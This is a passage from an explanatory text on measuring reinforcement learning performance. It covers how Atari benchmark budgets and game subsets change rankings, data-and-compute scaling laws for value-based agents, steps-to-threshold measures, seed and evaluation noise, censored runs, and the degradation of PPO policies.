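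Rankings also reverse at the large budget. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with Sarsa(λ), the older algorithm with hand-designed features, on 60 games. The table gives each algorithm's average scores on the five games that Bellemare and colleagues had set aside for tuning.

| Game | Sarsa(λ), 10 million frames | DQN, 10 million frames | Sarsa(λ), 200 million frames | DQN, 200 million frames |
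|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,088 | 1,733 | 4,395 | 2,867 |
| Beam Rider | 1,149 | 694 | 2,232 | 5,701 |
| Freeway | 28.7 | 13.8 | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| Seaquest | 748 | 312 | 1,403 | 1,486 |
| Space Invaders | 458 | 212 | 760 | 824 |

Sarsa(λ) leads on all five games at 10 million frames, but DQN leads on four of them at 200 million. Over all 60 games, DQN is ahead on fewer than 20% at 10 million frames, and the two are comparable at 100 million. Machado and colleagues attribute DQN's slow start partly to the need to learn its own features from the screen. Some of the final gaps are too small to trust. DQN's 83-point lead on Seaquest, for instance, comes from five runs whose scores had a standard deviation of 741.

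Extending training from 100 to 200 million frames often made little difference. Sarsa(λ) improved by a statistically significant amount on 22 of the 60 games and DQN on 18, though with only five runs of DQN per game, the test could have missed real gains.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues varied the hyperparameters of two algorithms tuned for Atari 100k, data-efficient Rainbow and a DQN variant called DrQ(ε), in about 108,000 training runs. They ran each setting five times on each of the 26 games, both with 100,000 steps and with 100 times as much data (40 million frames).

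The best settings for the small budget of 100,000 steps were mostly not the best for the large budget of 40 million frames. With the small budget, agents did best when they updated the network on every step and poorly when they updated it every six steps. With the large budget, updating every six steps was much better than updating on every step. Convolutional layers a quarter of the standard width were the worst choice for the small budget and the best for the large one. The best multi-step returns were around 10 steps long for the small budget, but as short as one step for data-efficient Rainbow with the large budget.

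Obando-Ceron and colleagues measure such reversals by ranking the values of a hyperparameter in each condition and finding the largest change in rank for each value. They divide each change by the number of values minus one, then average over the values. For example, if three values rank 1, 2, 3 at the small budget and 3, 2, 1 at the large one, the changes are 2, 0 and 2. Dividing by two gives 1, 0 and 1, so the score is 0.67. A score of 0 means that the ranking never changed. Scores comparing the two algorithms were all below 0.5, so a good setting for one was often good for the other. Scores comparing games were the highest.

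Castro cites this study as evidence that the ranking of algorithms depends on experiment length, although the study ranks settings of the same algorithm. Settings can strongly affect how algorithms rank, however. In the dispute over SimPLe, retuning alone moved Rainbow from well behind SimPLe to level with it or better.

### Rankings and the choice of games

Running 200 million frames on 60 games takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use a subset, and the subsets differ from paper to paper. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several of them, using five runs per game and the interquartile mean of human-normalised scores. Which algorithm ranked higher depended heavily on the subset, even though Rainbow was designed to improve on DQN.

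Converted to human-normalised scores, the results that van Hasselt and colleagues published for 26 games have a mean of 0.36 for SimPLe and 0.29 for data-efficient Rainbow. SimPLe's higher mean is mainly due to its scores of 2.76 on Krull and 1.16 on Crazy Climber. Without those two games, the means are 0.23 for SimPLe and 0.25 for Rainbow. The paper emphasised that Rainbow has the higher median over all 26 games, 0.16 against 0.10 for SimPLe.

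A reader who saw only one of these averages could reach either conclusion, depending on which one it was. Castro recommends putting less weight on aggregate scores and analysing results game by game, partly because the games where an algorithm gains may have something in common. For researchers who cannot run the full suite, Castro also points to published subsets of five and ten games, chosen statistically so that their rankings agree with those on the full suite.

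### Choices that alter the task

Two papers that use the same game and the same data budget can still test agents on different tasks. Machado and colleagues recommend making sticky actions, the random action repeats that defeated the Brute, the standard, but Atari 100k does not use them. Sticky actions seem to matter little for agents that respond to the screen. DQN and Sarsa(λ) lost performance on only three of the 60 games, and Schwarzer and colleagues found no significant harm to BBF.

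Deciding when to end an episode is more troublesome. In many games the player has several lives. Mnih and colleagues ended a training episode whenever DQN lost a life, to teach it to avoid dying, but let test episodes run to the end of the game. Machado and colleagues advise against ending training episodes this way because it gives the agent game-specific information and can reduce performance. Castro found that the choice had a large effect on DQN's scores. The popular libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium don't end episodes at the loss of a life by default, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 do, so a researcher who changes library may change the task without noticing. Data-efficient Rainbow was trained with episodes that ended when the agent lost a life.

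Reward clipping changes the agent's objective. Most agents clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 during training, so that one learning rate can work for games with very different scoring. A reward of 1,000 then counts the same as a reward of 1, so the agent may prefer two small rewards to one large one. Researchers still report the unclipped score.

The discount factor determines how far discounted training departs from undiscounted scoring. A reward 100 steps away, or about 7 seconds of play, keeps 5% of its value at a discount factor of 0.97, 37% at 0.99 and 74% at 0.997. BBF raises its discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997 within a single run. Agents tend to score better when they optimise the discounted sum, so researchers have a practical reason to keep the mismatch. Castro asks them to state the discount factors for both training and scoring, and to use the same scoring factor for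 every algorithm they compare.

The best value also differs between games. In Obando-Ceron and colleagues' experiments at 40 million frames, data-efficient Rainbow did best with 0.99 on games including Alien and Breakout, but 0.99 was the worst value on Private Eye. On Gopher, lowering the value from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplied the return by about 4.5.

### What a score at 100,000 steps measures

Kaiser and colleagues intended Atari 100k to test learning from little data, which matters in fields such as robotics and healthcare, where experience is hard to collect. BBF is good evidence that the benchmark can encourage progress on that problem. With a five-hundredth of the data, it roughly matched DQN on both the benchmark's 26 games and the 29 games outside it, which are significantly harder. Most of BBF's design choices helped even more on these 29 games than on the benchmark's own.

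The benchmark may also reward aggressive settings. Data-efficient Rainbow and DrQ(ε) beat earlier methods without any new algorithmic idea, using settings that lose their advantage when there is more data. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's original settings may have been overtuned to 200 million frames, and data-efficient Rainbow's to 100,000 steps.

These two readings are compatible. If a robot can practise for only two hours, an algorithm that learns fast and then stagnates is a sensible choice. But the budget counts only the steps of the final runs. A researcher who tries 20 combinations of settings with five runs each uses 10 million steps per game before reporting a result at 100,000. The robot's owner could not run that search, but Atari researchers can because the emulator is fast. It takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step, while SimPLe's learned simulator needed about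 32 milliseconds per frame.

A score at 100,000 steps is therefore good evidence of how an algorithm performs with particular settings at that budget, but weak evidence of how it performs in general. Running the same settings for longer, as Schwarzer and colleagues did, is a fairly easy way to find out which algorithms' results depend on the short budget.

### Atari scores in 2026

Researchers still report results at both budgets. *From Observations to Events* (2026), which adds events to the simulators that agents learn, compares its agents with their baselines at 100,000 steps, where its learning curves end. *NASDAQ* (2026) tabulates scores for five algorithms at the same budget. The scores of four of these algorithms on six of the games appear below, next to the human reference. Rainbow here is an enhanced version, and DreamerV3 learns a simulator, as SimPLe did.

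| Game | Human | Rainbow | SPR | NASDAQ | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 728 | 923 | 1,183 | 1,118 |
| Bank Heist | 753 | 63 | 180 | 35 | 398 |
| Battle Zone | 37,188 | 12,422 | 10,634 | 4,880 | 20,300 |
| Boxing | 12.1 | 28 | 38 | 75 | 82 |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 14 | 13 | 17 | 10 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 6 | 21 | 13 | 0 |

All four algorithms beat the human tester on Boxing, but none comes close to the human score on Alien. Their ranking changes from game to game. On Freeway, DreamerV3 scores 0, whereas data-efficient Rainbow averaged 27.9 in 2019. The averages come from five runs and are often imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for *NASDAQ* on Freeway is 0 to 25. The DreamerV3 scores come from its original paper rather than from new runs, and the comparison leaves out BBF.

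At the large budget, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tests an agent that learns longer sequences of behaviour and chooses among them. Its main experiments use five runs of 200 million frames on each of ten difficult games, and its secondary experiments use three runs of 100 million frames. The main score is the average return over the last 10% of training, measured while the agent is still learning. The paper also reports the area under the learning curve, which readers can use to check whether an advantage at the end of training holds over the whole run.

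These specialised agents still outperform general-purpose AI models on most of the Atari games where *AtariBench* (2026) compared them. The paper tested current models that take images and text as input on 20 games. For 16 of these, it also included agents trained by reinforcement learning on that game alone, which came first on 14 and had an average rank of 1.19. The episodes lasted only 30 seconds and had no sticky actions, so the scores are not comparable with those from the 200-million-frame benchmark.

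## Steps to a return threshold: a control-task scaling study and a grid-world audit

The Atari benchmarks fix the number of steps and compare returns. Researchers can also fix the return and count the steps an algorithm needs to reach it, which lets them express the result in a unit whose cost they can estimate, such as hours of robot time. The count depends on how much computation the algorithm does per step and on luck in the test episodes, which can determine whether a run counts as reaching the threshold at all.

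### Reading a crossing off a noisy curve

In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) measured how much data three algorithms need to reach a chosen return on 12 simulated control tasks, mostly making a robot walk, run or stand. All three are value-based, meaning that a neural network learns to predict the return that follows each action, and the agent comes to prefer the actions with the highest predictions. The best known is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which they ran on four tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection that includes Ant and HalfCheetah.

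The control-task scaling study puts all returns on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On Ant, a raw return of 6,625 counts as 1,000, so a target of 700 is a raw return of about 4,640. The study averages the learning curves over the seeds and smooths the average with isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with the closest sequence that never falls. The data requirement D_J is the number of steps at which the smoothed curve reaches the target return J.

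The last five scores of the invented run B are 75, 90, 70, 95 and 100. Isotonic regression replaces the 90 and the 70 with their average, 80. The raw score reaches 90 at 700,000 steps, but the smoothed score reaches it only at 900,000. A short-lived peak therefore no longer counts, and the researcher needs no rule about consecutive results. However, the crossing point now depends on later scores. If training had stopped at 700,000 steps, the smoothed curve would have reached 90 there. Rybkin and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed curve can be far from the true returns when a run deteriorates, and accept this because they only want to know the least data needed to reach the target.

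Because the seeds are averaged first, D_J also describes the average curve, which may not resemble any single run. If three of five runs reach 100 and the other two stay at 0, the average reaches only 60. It never reaches a threshold of 70, although three runs did, and it passes a threshold of 50, although two runs learned nothing.

### Updates per step

Value-based algorithms can learn from the records in their replay buffer any number of times. The updates-to-data ratio, written σ, is the number of learning updates per environment step. For the Atari agents it ranged from 0.25 for the original Rainbow to 8 for BBF.

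A higher ratio gets more out of each step, but only up to a point, because the network overfits the stored records and gradually loses its ability to learn new predictions (plasticity loss). Rybkin and colleagues monitored overfitting by comparing the prediction error on randomly chosen stored records with the error on the 16 newest ones, a small validation set that changes constantly. Smaller batches, meaning fewer records per update, reduce overfitting, and lower learning rates reduce plasticity loss. On the Gym tasks, their fitted batch size and learning rate both fall by about a fifth each time the ratio doubles. These adjusted settings needed less data than the usual practice of tuning at one ratio and keeping the same settings at all others, and their advantage grew with the ratio.

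With these adjustments, the data requirement follows a power law with an offset:

D_J(σ) ≈ D_min + (β / σ)^α

Here β and α are fitted constants. As σ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the requirement approaches D_min, the amount of data the task demands however much the agent computes. Nobody can measure D_min in a run, because it is the limit of the fitted curve. The fit for the four Gym tasks is:

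D_J(σ) ≈ D_min × (1 + (4.02 / σ)^0.69)

The minimum data requirement, D_min, is 270,000 steps on Ant and 78,000 on HalfCheetah. At about four updates per step, the agent needs twice the minimum. Rybkin and colleagues fitted the formula without two of the update-to-data ratios, then predicted the data requirement at those ratios, and they report that the formula extrapolates reliably. They leave open whether any theory justifies its form.

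### Paying for samples with computation

The computation needed to reach the target is:

C_J(σ) ≈ 10 × N × B(σ) × σ × D_J(σ)

N is the number of parameters in the network and B is the batch size. The 10 is the number of operations per parameter and record in one update, from three forward passes at 2 operations each and one backward pass at 4. The table below applies the fitted formulas to Ant, with N = 150,000. The last column adds 5 billion operations per environment step to account for the data, a figure Rybkin and colleagues use on the Gym tasks to imitate running time.

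| Updates per step | Batch size | Steps to target | Operations (quadrillions) | Operations plus price of steps (quadrillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 448 | 975,000 | 0.66 | 5.53 |
| 2 | 352 | 707,000 | 0.75 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 288 | 541,000 | 0.93 | 3.64 |
| 8 | 224 | 438,000 | 1.18 | 3.37 |
| 16 | 176 | 374,000 | 1.58 | 3.45 |

Going from 1 to 16 updates per step reduces the steps to the return threshold by 62% and multiplies the operations by 2.4. The savings shrink quickly, from 268,000 steps for the first doubling to 64,000 for the last.

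Every row uses SAC. If one paper reported that its method reaches the target on Ant in 438,000 steps and another reported 975,000, the whole difference could come from the number of updates per step. A claim about sample efficiency therefore needs a stated compute budget, or at least the number of updates per step for every algorithm compared. The dispute over SimPLe and Rainbow was partly about this setting.

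The best ratio of updates to steps depends on how much computation a step is counted as. If a step counts as 5 billion operations, the row with 8 updates per step has the lowest total. At 1 billion, it would be the row with 2. On Isaac Gym, a simulator that can quickly produce billions of steps, Rybkin and colleagues count a step as only 10,000 operations, and their agents made one update for every 1,024 to 65,536 steps. A real robot would be at the other extreme, with each step counted as far more operations.

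The amount of data that extra computation saves also varies. By the fitted formulas, going from 1 to 8 updates per step cuts the data needed by 55% on the Gym tasks but by 28% on the tasks from DeepMind Control, another collection of simulated robots. Rybkin and colleagues ran a newer algorithm with a much larger network on DeepMind Control, so the difference may come from the algorithm as much as from the tasks.

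Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added the size of the network to the law:

D_J(σ, N) ≈ D_min + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

A larger network also reduces the data requirement, and processors can do much of its extra work in parallel, whereas updates have to happen one after another. In the Ant example, the number of updates rises from 975,000 to 6 million, a factor of 6.1, so the waiting time may rise more than the 2.4-fold increase in operations suggests. When Fu and colleagues compared ways of using the same amount of computation, putting any increase only into more updates required 26% more data on average than their recommended mix, and putting it only into a larger network required 11% more. Two algorithms that use the same amount of computation can thus still differ in steps to threshold because one of them divides it badly between updates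 and network size. On four tasks, the law's predictions were off by 10% on average for the combinations used in the fit and by 18% for combinations outside their range.

Neither paper predicts how much more data a higher target return will need. As both explain, return can be arbitrary and does not change smoothly, so a law for a target of 700 is of little use for predicting the data needed to reach 800. Both instead extrapolate over the total budget and fit the constants separately for each target.

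### Thresholds taken from a rival's score

Liu and colleagues tested RINSE, which trains PPO for a few rounds, estimates which records harmed the result, removes them and retrains from the same starting point. For each task, they set thresholds at 90%, 95% and 100% of the highest return reached by standard PPO, the competing algorithm. They divided the number of steps RINSE took to first reach each threshold by the number PPO took, then averaged the three ratios. An average below 100% means that RINSE needed less data than PPO.

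With A as the reference, whose peak is 80, the thresholds are 72, 76 and 80. A reaches all three at 400,000 steps. B reaches them at 600,000, 700,000 and 700,000, so its ratios are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.75, which average 167%. With B as the reference, the thresholds are 90, 95 and 100, and A never reaches any of them, so the measure works only if the new method can match the reference.

Averaging several thresholds makes it less likely that one lucky choice decides the result, but it can also hide a disagreement. Liu and colleagues also published results for the 100% threshold alone. On Ant the two versions agree almost exactly, with RINSE needing 74.9% of PPO's steps on the average and 74.7% at the single threshold. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the figures are 63.9% and 77.2%. RINSE's running time on Hopper is 88.9% of PPO's on the three-threshold average but 107.5% at the 100% threshold, so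 the two measures disagree about which algorithm is faster. Liu and colleagues describe the three-threshold version as slightly more stable, but its standard errors are larger in all 24 of the comparisons they report. Each comparison has only three seeds, so the standard errors are rough. Readers would learn more from three separate ratios than from their average.

Ant is another task where extra computation reduces the number of samples needed. RINSE uses a quarter less data than PPO but takes 3% more time, because estimating the records' influence and retraining add 112% to the computation in each round.

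A threshold that is a percentage of a rival's score looks less arbitrary than a round number, but several choices remain hidden in it:

- The rival's peak depends on how well the researcher tuned it and how long it ran. PPO peaked at 734 on Ant after about 2 million steps, which is 11% of the 6,625 that Rybkin and colleagues treat as the top of the scale. The two papers measure steps to threshold on the same robot, but in very different parts of the learning curve.
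- Luck inflates the peak, and the threshold with it.
- The rival reaches 100% of its own peak, by definition, at the moment of its best test. If its curve is still rising, this is close to the end of the run, which makes the rival look slow. If the curve is flat, the moment is mostly a matter of chance.

A fixed threshold avoids these problems, but researchers still have to decide what it represents. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that time to threshold can measure an agent's mastery of a task or its ability to generalise, depending on where they set the threshold.

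*Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) proposes using every threshold by taking the area under the curve of time to threshold. For thresholds from 0 to 80, A needs 225,000 steps on average and B needs 400,000. The researcher no longer has to choose a single threshold, but still has to decide where the range ends, since A has no time to threshold above 80.

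### Separating seed, map and test noise

A run may cross a return threshold because the agent learned the task or because it got lucky in testing. Reveron-Fonseca measured how much each contributes. The study began by comparing two agents on a 7-by-7 grid in the XLand-MiniGrid environment, where an agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. Each agent sees only a small area in front of it, so remembering what it has seen should help. One agent had a recurrent network (an LSTM), which carries information from step to step, and the other had a plain network without memory (an MLP).

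Reveron-Fonseca trained the LSTM and the MLP on the same 30 seeds, for 200,000 steps per run. Every 10,000 steps, the current policy played each of 32 validation maps once. The finished policy played each of 64 test maps once, and the run's final success is the share it solved. Both agents chose their actions partly at random, even in tests, so Reveron-Fonseca saved every checkpoint and later replayed it three times with new random numbers. The LSTM solved 84.0% of the test maps and the MLP 58.9%. The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one.

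The analysis splits each result into parts:

y = μ + a + b + c + e

Here y is the result of one seed on one map in one replay, and μ is the overall average. The term a is the effect of the training seed, b is the effect of the map, which may be hard for every seed, and c is the extra effect of combining a particular seed with a particular map. The remainder, e, is evaluation noise, which arises because the same policy can succeed on a map once and fail on it the next time.

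For the MLP, the variances of these four effects are 0.0032 for the seed, 0.0911 for the map, 0.0184 for the combination and 0.1313 for the noise. Averaging over 64 maps divides the combination and noise variances by 64, so the variance between the final scores of different MLP runs is 0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64 = 0.0055. The seed accounts for 58% of this, the combination for 5% and the noise for 37%. The noise share is 16% for the LSTM and 25% for the gap between the two architectures.

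The effect of the map drops out of the comparison between the two architectures because both play the same 64 maps, but it matters for any claim about new maps. For the MLP, it adds 0.0911/64 to the variance of the average, which alone gives a 95% interval of about ±7.4 points. Only more maps can narrow that interval, however many seeds are run.

Reveron-Fonseca also gives a yes/no verdict, counting the task as acquired after two consecutive validation results of at least 75%, or a higher threshold if the agent already did well before training. Of the 30 LSTM runs, 26 acquired the task, while none of the MLP runs did. Replaying the saved checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Evaluation noise accounts for 76% of the variance.

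The small tests explain much of this. A result of 75% means 24 successes on 32 maps. A policy with a true success rate of 80% on every map would fall below 24 on about 17% of tests. Near the threshold, a difference of one or two maps can change the verdict, which does not show how close the result was. The crossing time comes from the same noisy tests, but the audit measured the noise only in the verdict.

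### How many seeds a claim needs

Reveron-Fonseca turns the variances into a number of seeds. To detect a true gap δ between two algorithms trained on the same seeds, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real gap, a researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ², rounded up

where V is the variance of the gap from one seed to the next:

V = seed variance + (seed-and-map variance) / maps + (noise variance) / (maps × replays)

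The noise variance of the gap is 0.2111. With 64 maps and one evaluation, it contributes 0.2111/64 = 0.0033. This is 25% of V, so V is about 0.013. For a gap of 10 percentage points, n = 7.84 × 0.013 / 0.01 = 10.2, which rounds up to 11 seeds. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of seeds.

| Measure | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap, three evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
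| Final success | 3 | 11 | 43 | 9 |
| Area under the learning curve | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Task acquired (yes/no) | 24 | 93 | 369 | 46 |

Extra evaluations reduce the requirement for final success only a little, because most of the variance in final success comes from real differences between seeds. They halve the requirement for the verdict, whose variance is mostly noise.

A gap of the same size means something different on each scale, so the table does not show that the area is the best measure or that the verdict is nearly useless. The LSTM led by 25.1 points in final success and 87 in the verdict, but by only 5.8 in area because both curves were low for the first half of training. For these gaps, the formula gives about 2 seeds for final success, 6 or 7 for the area and 2 for the verdict. The verdict can therefore show that one algorithm learns a task and another does not, but it is poor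 at comparing two algorithms that both usually learn it, which is the more common situation in published comparisons.

The variances come from one small task, one learning algorithm and two small networks, so the seed counts won't apply to other experiments. Other experiments can still use the method, because a short pilot with replayed checkpoints is enough to estimate V.

### The sealed panel

Even a statistically reliable gap between the LSTM and the MLP can be explained wrongly, because the LSTM was four times larger and could also count the steps of an episode. Counting is useful here because the reward for the ball shrinks with time and the episode ends after 32 steps.

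Reveron-Fonseca tested these explanations on a sealed panel of 64 new maps. The selection program drew the maps without loading any model and excluded any layout that already appeared among the study's other 192 maps. Reveron-Fonseca fixed the main analysis before opening the panel, and the software blocks reopening it with a different analysis. For each new 300,000-step run, the checkpoint with the best validation score played every map four times.

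The LSTM solved 95.0% of the sealed episodes. An MLP of about the same size solved 65.1%, and 91.7% when it also received the current time step as an input. The LSTM's lead of 3.3 points over the MLP with the clock was far below the 15 points that Reveron-Fonseca had set in advance as evidence for memory. The two agents also took a similar number of steps to reach the threshold, with a median of 175,000 for the LSTM and 180,000 for the MLP with the clock, and every run of both acquired the task. Seeds and replays could not have revealed the mistake of crediting the original gap to memory, because the gap was real. Finding the mistake required an extra control agent. The sealed maps made it unlikely that earlier tuning had shaped the answer.

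### Runs that never reach the threshold

The same experiments show that leaving out failed runs can easily distort a count of steps. An LSTM whose memory was erased at every step learned the task after a median of 240,000 steps, and a plain network that saw its last four observations and the clock took 270,000. The LSTM looks faster, but these medians cover only the runs that succeeded, which were 2 of 20 for the LSTM and 5 of 10 for the plain network. Reveron-Fonseca prints these counts next to the medians. Without them, an algorithm that usually fails but occasionally succeeds early would look much better than it is.

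When a run fails, we still know that its time to threshold is longer than the budget. Statisticians call such a value censored. Suppose five runs have a budget of 1 million steps. Three cross the threshold after 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000 steps, and the other two never do. The table summarizes these runs in several ways and shows what happens to each summary if the researcher doubles the budget and the two runs still fail.

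| Summary | Budget of 1 million | Budget of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that crossed | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Average of the successful runs | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Median of all five runs | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Average with failures counted at the full budget | 580,000 | 980,000 |
| All steps divided by the number of successes | 967,000 | 1,633,000 |

The median of all runs needs no invented value for the failures, but it exists only if more than half of the runs cross.

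Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, counts each failed run as having used the full step budget, and reports the resulting average, called a restricted mean, next to the number of successes. The experiment used Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. The rules changed halfway through training, and Luo counted the steps each agent took to recover 80% of the best possible score, with a budget of 87,000 steps. When the reward moved to a new place, 14 of 18 DQN runs with a freshly emptied replay buffer recovered, with a restricted mean of 62,800 steps. Leaving out the four failures would have reduced this to about 56,000. Restricted means are comparable only between algorithms that had the same budget.

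Dividing all steps by the number of successes comes from the testing of optimisation algorithms, where *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes it as an estimate of the expected running time. This is the total number of steps it would take to get a success if someone restarted after every failure. *COCO* (2016), which describes a benchmarking platform for such algorithms, estimates the same quantity by simulation, drawing recorded runs at random until one is successful and adding up all their steps. If no run succeeds, the result is undefined. The measure suits a simulator, where restarting is easy, and it heavily penalises an algorithm for failing late. Restarting after a shorter step budget can make the same algorithm look much better.

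Whichever summary researchers choose, they should include every run in it and state the number of successes, the budget and the threshold. Luo's results also show that a step count means little when almost every run fails. After the controls were reversed, DQN with a buffer of 100,000 records recovered in 1 of 18 runs, and its restricted mean was 87,000 steps, the whole budget. When the buffer was emptied at the moment of the change, all 18 runs recovered, after an average of 9,600 steps.

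## Policy stability: which policy a PPO run ends with

A run that crosses a threshold may later fall below it, so the policy at the end of the step budget may be worse than one from halfway through the run. Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how much worse PPO's last policy is than its best one and how well researchers' usual methods for choosing a policy work.

They trained PPO with 30 seeds on each of seven simulated control tasks, using the default configurations of the popular library Stable-Baselines3 and published hyperparameters so that the runs would resemble ordinary practice. They ranked the policies by average return from the same 500 starting states, then ranked them again using a separate set of 500. The average correlation between the two rankings was between 0.986 and 0.999, depending on the task.

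### How far the last policy falls

Their measure of the fall is called degradation:

δ = (best − last) / (best − min(last, mean))

Here "best" is the highest return of any policy so far, "last" is the return of the current policy, and "mean" is the average return of all policies so far. Degradation is 0 when the current policy is the best so far and 1 when its return is at or below the mean.

The invented run B had scored 10, 20, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 and 70 by 800,000 steps. Its best score is 90, its last is 70 and its mean is 50, so its degradation is (90 − 70) / (90 − 50) = 0.5. Degradation was 0 at the previous test and returns to 0 at the next, when B scores 95.

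The median degradation was 0.02 on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, 0.10 on BipedalWalker, 0.12 on Swimmer, 0.23 on Hopper, 0.30 on Ant, 0.32 on HalfCheetah and 0.44 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Echevarrieta and colleagues also divided each run into initial, learning and convergence phases, and found a median below 0.5 in 18 of the 21 combinations of task and phase. They suggest that degradation grows with task complexity. The order of the tasks roughly fits this, but seven tasks are too few to establish it.

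Degradation can be high even when a run has lost very little return. Suppose a run reaches its ceiling almost at once and then fluctuates between 98 and 102, with a mean of 100. If the last policy scores 100, the run's degradation is 1, the maximum, although that policy is only 2 points below the best. By comparison, B lost 20 points and had a degradation of 0.5. The same effect helps explain why degradation was highest in the initial phase, when untrained policies fluctuate around a low average.

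### Last, best in training or best in validation

Libraries differ in which policy they return. Echevarrieta and colleagues compared three rules:

- Keep the last policy. This is the default in Stable-Baselines3.
- Keep the policy with the best recent training episodes. The libraries Sample Factory and RL Games offer this rule, which costs nothing extra. In the experiment, the estimate averaged the last 50 episodes.
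- Keep the policy with the best validation episodes, which the researcher runs separately from training. In the experiment, each check used five episodes from fixed starting states, and the program skipped a check if it expected the total cost of validation to exceed 20% of the cost of learning.

They scored the chosen policy by its selection accuracy:

α = (chosen − worst) / (best − worst)

If B's training stops at 800,000 steps, the last policy has an accuracy of (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75. For the validation rule, "best" also includes the policies that PPO would have found by training further instead of validating, so the score accounts for the time spent on validation.

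The typical loss was modest, with median accuracy above 0.75 in 61 of the 63 combinations of task, phase and rule. The two exceptions, one for the last policy and one for the training rule, were below 0.25. Accuracy was lowest in the initial phase, especially on Ant, but few researchers would stop a run that early. This tempers the paper's warning that common practice can miss the best policy by a wide margin. On LunarLander, keeping the last policy worked well.

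A policy chosen with an accuracy above 0.75 can still have a considerably lower return than the best one, because accuracy is measured from the worst policy of the run. If the worst policy scores −200, the best 300 and the chosen one 200, the accuracy is 0.8, but the chosen policy's return is a third lower than the best. A median also gives little information about the unluckiest seeds.

Direct comparisons between the rules favour validation more clearly. The table shows how often one rule chose a better policy than another, for runs that degraded to different degrees.

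| Comparison | Degradation below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation beats training data | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training data beats last | 44% | 61% | 80% |

These percentages count wins, whatever their size, so a 100% record is compatible with small gains.

The training rule does only slightly better than keeping the last policy because its estimates are poor. The last 50 episodes come from several successive policies, include random exploratory actions and begin from different starting states. PPO has also just used the same data to update the policy. In the plotted runs, the training estimate was smoother than the true return and often showed a drop late or not at all. Five validation episodes gave a much closer estimate, although the 20% limit on validation kept the program from checking every policy. Validation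 time is hard to plan in advance because on most of the tasks good policies stay upright longer, so their episodes take longer to run.

The selection rule also affects how much training appears to have been necessary. Echevarrieta and colleagues define selection efficiency as the share of the run that had passed when PPO first reached the return of the chosen policy. B first scored 70 or more at 600,000 steps, so keeping its last policy at 800,000 steps gives an efficiency of 0.75. Median efficiency was at least 0.75 in 19 of 21 cases for validation, 12 for the training rule and 6 for the last policy. Part of the inefficiency came from running too long. On Hopper, for example, PPO usually stopped improving about a third of the way through.

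Echevarrieta and colleagues chose the number of episodes and the cost limit by trying several values on their own runs and keeping the most accurate ones. They tuned both the validation rule and the training rule this way, which may make them look better than they are compared with the last-policy rule, which has no settings. Their results also cover only PPO, and an algorithm with a replay buffer may produce more policies to check within the same budget.

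### Spread over time, worst drops and spread across runs

Long before this study, Chan and colleagues proposed measuring several kinds of instability separately. The simplest alternative is to measure the variance of the scores after a run has levelled off, but this leaves out the earlier part of the run and all other runs.

Their measures use the drawdown and the changes between successive tests, dᵢ = Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁. To measure spread, they use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. To measure risk, they use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst results:

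CVaR_α(X) = average of X over the cases where X ≤ q_α

Here q_α is the value below which a fraction α of the results fall. With α = 0.05, CVaR is the average of the worst 5%.

| Measure | Calculation | What variance after convergence misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over time | Interquartile range of dᵢ in a sliding window | Swings during learning, without penalising steady improvement |
| Short-term risk | CVaR of dᵢ | A sudden drop followed by recovery, at any point in the run |
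| Long-term risk | CVaR of the drawdown | A slow slide made of many small losses |
| Spread across runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing each run | Runs that settle at different levels |
| Risk across runs | CVaR of the final scores of all runs | A minority of runs that fail |

Run B shows why spread and risk need separate measures. Its nine changes are 10, 10, 15, 15, 15, 15, −20, 25 and 5. The middle half of them lies between 10 and 15, so the interquartile range is 5. It would still be 5 if the drop of 20 had been a gain of 10. The short-term risk reflects the drop because it is computed from only the worst changes.

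A slow decline is easy to miss. Suppose a run peaks at 100 and then loses 2 points on each of the next ten tests. The last three scores are 84, 82 and 80, with a standard deviation of only 2. The changes between tests are all equal during the decline, so their spread is 0, and the worst single drop is 2 points. Only the drawdown reflects the full 20-point loss.

Chan and colleagues applied the measures to five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs of 2 million steps per task. SAC and TD3, another algorithm for continuous control, had similar median returns, the highest of the five. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, but both did relatively poorly on the measures that test a finished policy over many episodes. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly higher median score than IQN, a different extension of DQN, but IQN did better on many of the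 reliability measures.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the spread over time and across runs to study how the choice of reward affects training, and applies CVaR to the test episodes of finished policies. These measures depend on the window size, the smoothing, the length of the runs and whether the scores are online or offline, so Chan and colleagues ask researchers to report these settings and keep them the same for every algorithm.

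### Why policies fall back

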